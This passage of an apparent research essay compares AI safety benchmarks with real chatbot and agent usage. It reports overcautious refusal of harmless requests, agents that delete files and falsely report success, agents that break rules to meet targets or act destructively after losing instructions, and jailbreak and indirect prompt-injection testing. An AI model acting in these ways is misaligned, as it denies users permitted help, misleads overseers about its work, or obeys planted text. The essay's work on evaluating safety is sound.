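The classifiers wrongly flagged many conversations about job applications, perhaps because a résumé is full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless programming questions about security. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play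 on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests they missed. The flagged share of traffic can therefore be too high for one subject and too low for another, and a single correction factor can't fix both.

The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. Those ratings correlated well with human ratings on the 200 reviewed conversations (rank correlation 0.84). But the comparison can't reveal a kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

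### Rare behaviour and missing customers

Minimum cluster sizes protect users by removing unusual conversations, but estimates of catastrophic risk depend on those conversations. Anthropic says only that each published insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, a behaviour would then have to occur in at least one in 20,000 to get its own cluster, even if the algorithm grouped every instance together. A behaviour ten times rarer would appear about five times. K-means would put those five conversations in the nearest clusters, where they might be mistaken for harmless requests such as chemistry homework.

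Anthropic removes the minimum for safety work, but this solves only part of the problem, because five conversations are still unlikely to form a cluster. Screening for a rare subject first, as Anthropic did for the elections, works better because the whole sample is then about that subject. However, someone must already have thought of the subject. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

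The 2024 study also excluded the Team and Enterprise plans and everything sent through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but kept those results internal. The published results cover individuals using a chat window and omit most automated requests and the products that other companies build on Claude.

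### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI's researchers chose their categories in advance for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. An internal tool removed personal details, and none of the researchers saw any messages. A model, GPT-5 mini for most labels, then classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context, because a message like "10 more" means nothing alone. It recorded whether the message was for work, whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something, and which of 24 topics and 332 work activities the message matched. GPT-5 labelled whether the user seemed satisfied.

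Fixed labels make it easy to compare one month with another, whereas a new Clio run may divide the same subjects differently. But with fixed labels, researchers learn only about the categories they listed. Anthropic's researchers also used fixed labels for *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), matching Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks. They got similar answers to many questions when they matched whole clusters instead.

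Chatterji and colleagues tested their labels on messages from WildChat that their own staff had labelled by hand, 149 for most categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The model's kappa with the most common human label was 0.83 for work, 0.74 for asking, doing or expressing, 0.56 for broad topics and only 0.14 for satisfaction. On everything except satisfaction, this beat the average agreement between two humans. That comparison flatters the model a little, because a majority of three people is a steadier target than any one of them. The test also says nothing directly about ChatGPT's users, who are a much broader group than WildChat's visitors.

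The bigger limitation for safety research is that none of the 24 topics is a kind of harm. A request for malware would presumably count as computer programming, and a question about poisons as specific information. The topic shares are good evidence of what people want from ChatGPT, but they don't show how common harmful requests are.

The exclusions make this worse. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, banned accounts, and deleted conversations. These choices are reasonable in an economics paper, but people whom OpenAI bans for abuse send some of the worst requests, and users probably delete their most sensitive conversations more often than ordinary ones.

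The way a company samples conversations can also change its results. Suppose 90 people ask one question each and ten people have conversations of 20 turns. The long conversations are 10% of conversations but 69% of turns. Anthropic sampled conversations for its general study, so each counted once. For its comparison of languages, it sampled replies and then removed duplicates, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI took one message per conversation and adjusted the totals for each day's message volume. That adjustment would not give a long conversation more weight than a short one on the same day, although the paper reports shares of messages. Calculating a failure rate per 100,000 turns requires shares of turns, so neither company's published shares fit the calculation exactly.

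| | *Clio*, general study | Chatterji and colleagues | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000,000 Claude.ai conversations, 17 to 24 October 2024 | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | About 250,000 conversations for each of three teams, April to May 2026 |
| Labels | Clusters that models form and name | Fixed lists | Clusters, based on questions from outside researchers |
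| Exclusions | Team, Enterprise and API customers, and accounts whose data Anthropic does not retain | Business, Enterprise, Education and API customers, under-18s, logged-out users, opt-outs, deleted conversations, banned accounts | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| What outsiders can check | Prompts and results on public logs | Prompts and the labels for 100,000 WildChat messages | Aggregate data that Anthropic has reviewed |

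### Letting outsiders in

This year Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside institutions design studies with it. Anthropic believes this is the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Stanford and Oxford each studied Claude.ai. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Claude Code use before and after a model release. The Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

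The outside teams chose the questions, but Anthropic drew the samples, ran the analysis and paid for it. Anthropic also reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing the results. This review gives users more protection, but it also means the company sees the findings first and decides which ones to share.

Filtering can happen even earlier. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 random Claude.ai conversations, but before sharing the data Anthropic removed those that broke its usage policies. These were fewer than 5%, or about 13,000 conversations if the share was close to that limit. The removal does little harm to a study of how people work with Claude, but it would be a problem for estimating how often people misuse Claude. The smaller version of WildChat-4.8M has the same problem, but researchers can use its fuller version instead, and this dataset doesn't have one.

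## How safety test prompts are written and how far they are from real requests

People who write safety tests seldom have access to a company's private traffic, so they write a list of harmful requests themselves, have a model generate one, collect prompts that red-teamers have tried, or pick examples from whatever logs they can get. Each method gives a different person or program control over which requests the test includes and in what proportions.

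### Who chooses the prompts

Researchers who write their own test prompts decide which requests to include and how many of each kind. If a team writes twice as many prompts about fraud as about weapons, fraud counts double in the score, regardless of what people really ask for. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, from 2024, contains 400. Kaur calls them the two most widely cited adversarial benchmarks, even though they are now old by the standards of the field.

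Adding harmless prompts to a safety test doesn't make the mix realistic. In *TRACE* (2026), a test for models that reason at length before answering, 57% of the 1,993 prompts are unsafe. In ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues judged 7.1% of the messages toxic. The two teams define harm differently, but that difference is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

Models now write many safety test prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates AIR 2024, the test set from which Yu and colleagues took their refusal rates. Its developers had a group of models turn 31 clauses from laws, standards and international commitments into prompts, with far less human review than the original needed. Seventeen of the clauses are American, and ten of those come from one document by NIST, the US standards agency. Six come from China's internet regulator. The developers say this distribution reflects how much AI legislation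 each place has produced. That is a reasonable way to check compliance with rules, but if every clause yields the same number of prompts, about a third of the test comes from the NIST document.

To build one fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI instructed attacker models to get past the refusals of its earlier models, then tested GPT-6 Astra on the set. The earlier models scored worse than Astra. OpenAI says this is expected because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of some kind of request, but on different requests. A set made from the older model's failures will give the older model a score near zero and the newer one a score near 100%. Astra may also have learned one attacker's style in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that supplied no training data.

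Test prompts also come from human red-teamers. OpenAI describes some of Astra's tests as drawn from production and from adversarial human red-teaming. The prompts in red-teaming tests depend on whom the company recruits, what it asks them to attack, and which attacks work. Kaur points out that a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred, because the messages aren't independent. A failure rate per prompt therefore means very little for such a set.

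A random sample of a usage log comes closest to the mix of requests users actually send. ToxicChat drew on messages that visitors sent to one demo over two weeks, and 1.75% of them were jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it instead took the 200 WildChat conversations whose last user message scored highest in each category of its moderation classifier. These conversations are real, but they are only the top-scoring 0.02% of the log in each category. This method excludes harmful requests that the classifier scored low, which are probably also the hardest for a model to recognise.

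OpenAI now tests its models on Challenging Prompts, which are past user prompts that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant's share of safe replies to these prompts ranged from 95.7% for non-violent illegal activity to 70.3% for gore. Because the prompts were chosen because earlier models had failed on them, the gore figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles three in ten gory requests. The same document describes a test for factual errors that uses conversations users had flagged as wrong.

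In one of the card's tests, OpenAI checks whether the model treats people differently according to their names. It uses more than 600 prompts that it chose to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divides the result by ten. This conversion is crude, but OpenAI has at least written down how it assumes test results relate to deployment, which testers seldom do. For the Challenging Prompts, it gives a warning but no conversion.

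Anthropic bases its safety test prompts on its Usage Policy and adds prompts as the policy grows. In August 2025, its tests of single requests covered a wide range of topics in the policy, with clear violations in one set and harmless requests about sensitive subjects in another. By February 2026, it was also running harder versions of both sets, as well as tests with ambiguous context, on Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, for Claude Sonnet 5, it revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new adversarial behaviour.

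### What benchmark developers use themselves

The two companies' most prominent tests are therefore private, and a small interview study suggests that this is common. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The participants said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry said they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One of them called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts", in contrast to static published tests.

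The participants were fairly pessimistic about published tests. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone had adopted it. Another thought companies publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He was the only one who regularly updated his own benchmark. He expected new models to absorb any published prompt during training, so he estimated an expiry date for each data set. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because revision costs a lot and nobody rewards it.

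Li and colleagues acknowledge that five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the whole field, and participants may have wanted to look competent. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, so the answers are about a year old. Still, the participants' account fits what OpenAI has published. Its GPT-4.5 tests included a public benchmark alongside the WildChat selection, while its recent system cards begin with test sets built from its own production data.

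### Measuring the distance

Text similarity puts a number on how alike two texts are. One common method, TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. A word's number is its count in the text multiplied by log(*N* ÷ *d*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *d* is the number that contain the word. "The" therefore counts for almost nothing and "passport" counts for a lot. The usual way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine,

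cos(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ ÷ (√Σᵢ*a*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ*b*ᵢ²)

which is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. If every word had equal weight, two eight-word prompts with four words in common would score 0.5. Matching words misses paraphrases, so researchers often compare embeddings too, the same kind of list that Clio makes from its summaries.

Kaur used TF-IDF and embeddings to compare AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Similarity among the test prompts was 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embeddings, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between test prompts and real queries. The two methods gave close results, with test prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real queries.

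It is less clear how much this proves, because the comparison leaves out how similar real queries are to one another. Five hundred questions about baking bread would also resemble each other more than they resemble a random selection of what people ask chatbots. If the similarity among real queries is also around 0.06, a test prompt is no further from a typical real query than real queries are from each other, and the result mainly shows that the tests are narrow. If it is nearer 0.15, the tests are remote from ordinary use. I would guess it is around 0.06, because people ask chatbots about so many different things.

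Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections, which is zero when two collections are distributed identically. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and each was 0.014 to 0.020 from the LMSYS queries. Kaur concludes that the two tests sample a "narrow, partially redundant region" of adversarial prompts. "Redundant" is hard to reconcile with those distances, since the tests are about as far from each other as from real use. The distances do imply that combining the tests won't represent real traffic. The LMSYS queries are mostly ordinary use, and Kaur stresses that the result doesn't show how far the tests are from real attacks.

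Narrow prompt sets also give less precise results than their size suggests. Test authors often write prompts in families, by filling in a template or paraphrasing, and a model tends to respond similarly to every prompt in a family. If each family has ten prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, or about 153 if each family had 25 prompts.

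### Stated intent

Test prompts also tend to name the harm outright. One harmful query in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) asks how to get into an office's locked filing cabinet and steal confidential papers. Most thieves would ask only how to open the cabinet, as would someone who had lost the key to their own.

Lin and colleagues noticed that toxic content in chatbot conversations is often hidden in friendly-looking questions and instructions, whereas people on social media post their views directly. They trained the same small classifier on different collections of toxic text and tested it on ToxicChat. The classifier caught 37% of the toxic messages and 5% of the jailbreaks when trained on several older collections combined, and 69% and 84% when trained on examples from ToxicChat.

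*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested how far alarming words drive refusals. It varied the wording of a request separately from the harm the request would do, and measured how often a model refused each combination.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless request | 59% | 8% |

The wording greatly affected how often the model refused harmless requests but not harmful ones, which it already refused at the maximum rate. In a further test, where that rate was below the maximum, the model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming wording, 59% of harmful requests with plainer wording, and 12% of harmless requests with alarming wording. In the researchers' statistical model, real harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming wording by about 1.7.

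These results weaken one objection to overt test prompts, that models refuse them only because of their vocabulary. But the harmful requests in the experiment still asked for something harmful. The experiment doesn't cover requests whose harm depends on who is asking and why, where the text itself may contain nothing harmful.

The 59% refusal rate on harmless prompts matters more in real traffic than in a test. Suppose 1,000 requests contain alarming words and ten of them are harmful. A model with the refusal rates in the table would refuse all ten and about 584 of the 990 harmless ones, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 37% of its refusals would be mistakes. The refusal rate on harmless everyday requests is probably lower than 59%, because researchers choose misleading harmless prompts for such experiments.

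Safety training can create these associations. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful queries with safe responses. For each model, it added an explicit refusal statement only to the responses, about 51 of them, whose queries contained one particular word, such as "kill", "drug" or "money". When tested on 250 harmless queries containing these words, each model complied less often with those containing the word paired with refusals in its training, and treated the others much as before. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that models also learned to associate refusal with innocuous parts of harmful training queries, including ordinary phrases that people use to ask for help.

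Developers have begun to test whether their systems can recognize intent that users don't state. Anthropic runs ambiguous-context tests, and OpenAI runs its self-harm and violence test conversations with and without a safeguard that gathers warning signs from a user's other conversations. These tests are closer to the problem a deployed system faces, although companies have to choose these cases for their difficulty too.

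### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, the classic test for it, has 250 safe prompts that researchers wrote by hand, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (which means stopping a computer program). *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists its successors, including OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts, and PHTest, with automatically generated prompts. These tests are as unrepresentative as AdvBench, but in the opposite direction, because they contain only harmless prompts that look dangerous.

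*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older over-refusal tests are close to saturated for current models, but OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, still produces refusals. A classifier run by Anthropic blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before Claude Opus 5 could finish a reply, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The two results need not conflict, because the prompts differ and a test of the model alone would not count what a classifier blocks.

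Blocking prompts can raise a safety score in the same way. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, entirely because moderation in the companies' APIs stopped the prompts before they reached the models. Users benefit from that filter too, but prompts that state their harmful purpose are presumably the easiest to filter, so the score may not carry over to vaguer requests.

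Fewer studies report refusal rates on real logs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested Beam, an open model, and two other models on 100,000 random prompts from the version of WildChat-4.8M without flagged conversations. It used only single-turn English conversations and removed exact duplicates and very long prompts. Beam refused 2.3% of the sample, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Beam had complied less readily with harmless test prompts that touched on dangerous subjects, and its developers infer that this caution doesn't extend to general harmless requests.

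Some of those refusals were presumably correct, since the classifier that cleaned the log will have missed some harmful prompts. The sample may also contain many near-identical prompts from scripts, because the developers deleted only exact duplicates. The difference between 2.3% and 2.7% is not safe to interpret either, because models can disagree about which replies are refusals. The two models that labelled refusals for *RAW* agreed on only 89% of first replies, though that sample contained a disproportionate share of risky conversations, which are harder to label.

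The older logs show much higher refusal rates for riskier prompts. Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model from 2023, refused 68% of the prompts in the *RAW* data that had even a slight moderation score. Refusals also change what a log contains. Because a model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, researchers can estimate how a refusal affects the user. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though GPT-3.5-turbo on WildChat leaned toward an increase, apparently because persistent users retried the request. A test author who samples from such a log may therefore get several copies of one person's request, or miss the follow-up questions that someone who gave up would have asked.

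### The case for unrepresentative tests

A random sample of real requests would be nearly useless for testing how a model handles some of the most serious ones, because they are so rare. Yu and colleagues estimate that self-harm content made up 0.05% of WildChat, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about five examples. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of the self-harm prompts in AIR 2024. If it failed equally often on real ones, a tester would need about nine million random prompts to see 100 failures, but only about 4,500 if every prompt were about self-harm.

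Kaur makes a more general argument, that a test is informative when safe and unsafe models respond to it differently. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one attempt draws harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability for an acceptably safe one. If *n* independent attempts produce nothing harmful, the result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

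With illustrative rates of *q*₁ = 0.001 and *q*₀ = 0.0005, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If a skilled red team has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, also illustrative rates, one clean attempt cuts the odds to a ninth. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. Estimating *q*₁ requires a model that is known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur notes that companies often build such models but almost never report the rate.

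The formula also shows why difficulty alone isn't enough. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against safe ones, five clean attempts provide less evidence than one by the more discriminating campaign. A test full of prompts that defeat every model can look severe but provide little evidence about which model is safer.

Test designers also depart from everyday requests because they want to imitate attackers, so a test that is far from everyday use could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

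These arguments justify changing how often a kind of request appears in a test much better than they justify changing how it is worded. Self-harm requests are rare, which is a good reason to fill a test with them but no reason to phrase them as nobody would. A tester with access to logs can oversample severe requests and keep the users' own words, including pasted text and earlier messages. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come close to this. Testers without that access would have to rely on the flagged parts of a few public logs, where most users were talking to models that are now several years old.

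## What people ask for, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

The public logs that outside testers can use come mostly from 2023 and 2024, when people used AI models mainly by typing into a chat window. Since then, a lot of coding has moved to agents and automated software, while ordinary chat has shifted towards personal questions. The direction of these changes is fairly clear, but their size is hard to measure because researchers sort requests into different categories and count them in different units.

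### The picture in 2023 and 2024

Coding was the largest subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations from a site where visitors try out and compare models. Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts into 20 topic clusters and had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts closest to the centre of each. Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics. The other 12 covered general knowledge, business questions, help with writing and similar uses.

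Zheng and colleagues describe coding questions as the majority, but they probably mean the largest group. Coding questions made up five of the 20 clusters, which would hold more than half of the prompts only if those five were more than twice the overall average size. The study excluded prompts longer than 1,536 characters, about 250 words, so it presumably dropped many requests that included a pasted file of code.

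The mix of requests in WildChat looks very different. Zhao and colleagues ran a small classifier, trained to copy GPT-4's labels, on the first messages of 1,000 of its English conversations. It labelled 61.9% as assisting or creative writing, 13.6% as analysis or explaining decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematical reasoning.

For *Clio*, Anthropic analysed a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of them, and writing, research and education each made up 6–10%.

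### One log, two answers

Anthropic also ran its tool on the two public logs, and coding made up between 15% and 25% of conversations in all three sources. For WildChat, that is at least twice the 6.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured.

Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a share of 6.7% in a sample of 1,000 has a 95% margin of error of only about 1.6 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues labelled only first messages in English, whereas Clio summarises what the user wanted over the whole conversation. A conversation that opens with "hi, can you help me?" and continues with a broken script might count as coding only in Clio's results.

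The category names probably matter more. "Assisting or creative writing" could cover almost any request to produce something, including a script, so a classifier might easily put some coding requests there. The 6.7% figure also looks too low next to Hicke and Tomlinson's 14.5% for the least active WildChat visitors, though they used different labels.

Clio's titles can mislead too. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up most of one top-level WildChat category, but Clio titled it "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials", which could make a reader think WildChat's users worked in marketing.

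These disagreements affect any failure rate weighted by traffic share. Suppose a model writes dangerously insecure code in 0.1% of coding conversations. If coding is 6.7% of traffic, that is about 7 failures per 100,000 total conversations, but if coding is 20%, the same model has 20.

How researchers collect evidence can affect the results even more than the labels they use. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. They contrast this with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, who collected posts by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles and ranked therapy and companionship first. People are presumably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that reworded an email.

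### ChatGPT from mid-2024 to mid-2025

Chatterji and colleagues applied the same labels to more than a year of messages, so their study shows change over time most clearly. The figures below are shares of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a personal training plan | about 29% | about 29% |
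| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, meaning programming, calculation and data analysis | 12% | about 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined early shifted towards personal use at about the same pace as everyone else, so the arrival of more casual users was only a minor factor.

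Work messages and technical help requests both grew in number between mid-2024 and mid-2025, even though their shares of ChatGPT traffic fell. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold. Multiplying the technical help shares by the daily totals gives roughly 54 million such messages a day in mid-2024 and 131 million in mid-2025. If ChatGPT had stayed equally unreliable at code, the number of bad answers about code would have more than doubled, even as they became a smaller part of traffic.

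Chatterji and colleagues suggest that some programming moved from ChatGPT to the API, code editors with built-in AI, and agents such as OpenAI's Codex. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages over the whole period, which they compare with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's 2025 study of economic tasks.

Much of that difference arises because Anthropic's study left out conversations with no plausible link to a job. Among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help made up just over 10% in July 2025, so the difference is closer to threefold. That estimate is still rough, because technical help includes more than programming, and OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations.

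### Coding agents and automated use

In Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude usage, coding made up a steady share of Claude.ai use for about a year. Computer and mathematical tasks peaked at 40% of conversations in March 2025, according to FAUN.dev. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* gives 36% for coding in the September 2025 report, and The Decoder gives 35% for February 2026.

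These figures are not directly comparable with Clio's 15–25% for 2024, so they don't show that coding on Claude.ai suddenly doubled. At least the first study in the series, the one Chatterji and colleagues cite, counted only conversations linked to a job, which raises the share of every remaining category.

Tasks on Claude.ai have become more varied. Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in its November 2025 sample, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. In its sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, taken just as it released Claude Opus 4.6, the top ten accounted for 19% (Anthropic, 2026).

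Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Automation means that Claude completes a task with little input from a person, as in "translate this document". Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works on the task with Claude or gets feedback. According to eWeek, coding made up about 44% of API traffic in the September 2025 report.

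PPC Land, a news site, gives trading as an example of automated API use. Software has Claude monitor market positions, propose specific investments and tell traders about market conditions, with little human involvement in the individual exchanges. A person using a chat might notice if Claude made up a price, but in an automated system the next program may act on it.

It is less certain whether automation is still growing in the API. PPC Land reports that it fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, and attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's summary mentions only a slight rise in augmentation. Both accounts can be correct only if many API requests are now classified as neither automation nor augmentation, so the drop may reflect the new classification more than a change in how businesses use the API.

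The Decoder also notes that coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code makes up a growing share of the traffic. By June, Anthropic (2026) described Claude sessions as increasingly made up of long-running agentic tasks, and it had changed its methods because chat transcripts no longer captured how people used the model. It now also labels each conversation by what Claude produced. In chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on its own for hours, explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the output.

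| Requests | When | Coding share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, labelled by Zhao and colleagues | April 2023 to May 2024 | 6.7% | First messages of 1,000 English conversations |
| WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Claude.ai, in *Clio* | 2023 to October 2024 | 15–25% | Conversations |
| ChatGPT, from Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to June 2025 | 4.2% | Messages on consumer plans |
| Claude.ai, from eWeek | Report of September 2025 | 36% | Claude.ai traffic |
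| Claude API, from eWeek | Report of September 2025 | about 44% | API traffic |
| Claude.ai, from The Decoder | February 2026 | 35% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Claude chat and Cowork, from Anthropic | Spring 2026 | about a sixth | Conversations, by what Claude produced |

The drop in coding's share from 35% to a sixth in the last two rows may partly reflect programmers moving to Claude Code. But the two rows use different classification schemes, and a conversation that explains how a program works counts as coding in one and as explanation in the other, so the two numbers don't measure a trend.

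### Messages, users and tokens

None of these percentages is a share of people. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users this spring, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly ask for help with other things. The survey left out infrequent users, and people chose whether to respond, so 23% isn't a reliable estimate of managers' share of all users.

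The mix of requests also looks different when measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those that build an app typically use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and those that produce an explanation use about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app therefore uses at least as many tokens as producing 15 explanations. If 5% of conversations built apps and 75% produced explanations, the two groups would use about the same number of tokens.

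Testers should choose a unit that fits the failure they want to count. A rate of false statements per 100,000 turns suits chat. In agentic use, a single turn can contain hours of work, but a per-turn rate counts it the same as a simple cooking question.

The mix of requests also depends on when the sample is taken. Personal conversations made up about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a sample of about a week, so a seasonal subject could look common or rare depending on the week. The company now samples continuously.

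### When a request leads to actions

In a chat, the user reads a reply and decides what to do with it. An agent may take many steps before anyone checks its work, so it can do harm even when the prompt and the final message both look fine. For example, a coding agent asked to tidy up a folder of old tests might delete the wrong files and report that all went well.

People also give an agent more freedom than a chatbot when they ask for the same thing. Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About a third of the difference arose because people ask Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they delegate more of the same task. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in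 chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

More capable models don't fully explain this. Claude Code ran on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic compared only sessions on the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Correcting a chat-based test for the new mix of topics would miss most of the change, because the chance of failure on a given topic may have changed too.

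Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, give several reasons why agents need their own safety tests. A filter can remove a harmful sentence before the user sees it, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a payment. One early mistake can also spoil every later step. And an agent reads web pages, emails and documents, where an attacker may have planted instructions. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The user has asked for something ordinary, so a log of user requests wouldn't contain the attack.

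Small error rates build up over many steps. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a 50-step turn is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Real steps are not independent, and a good agent may catch some of its mistakes, but a test that stops after three steps can't measure either effect.

Long sessions can fail in a way that short chats don't. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software around the agent summarizes the earlier part, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent may then do harm even without an attacker or a harmful request. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way, and found no benchmark that tests for this failure.

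### How agent safety tests compare with real use

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning the agent works with mock or real tools in an isolated setting. Four ran real tools inside software containers, which are closer to an ordinary computer, and one used live websites. In the remaining benchmark, a language model made up the tools' responses. So only five of the 40 came reasonably close to real use.

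The agents in these tests also have less power than many real ones. In 26 benchmarks, they could use only a fixed set of tools. In 24, some of them among those 26, the scoring recorded unsafe behaviour but not whether the agent did anything useful, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. In eight benchmarks, the pressure to misbehave came from the task itself, such as a performance target that is hard to meet honestly. These eight probably come closest to what goes wrong in everyday work. No benchmark focused mainly on the ordinary unreliability of agents, such as acting on invented facts or behaving differently when a request is reworded.

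Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. In ToolEmu, which uses made-up tool responses, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, harmless prompts led to unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of the tasks where safety was at stake. The argument is plausible, since an agent can't do much damage with a tool that barely works. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, models and definitions of failure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from realism.

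To see whether benchmarks at least agree with one another, the researchers gathered results for twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. If *m* tests each rank *n* models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total,

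*W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

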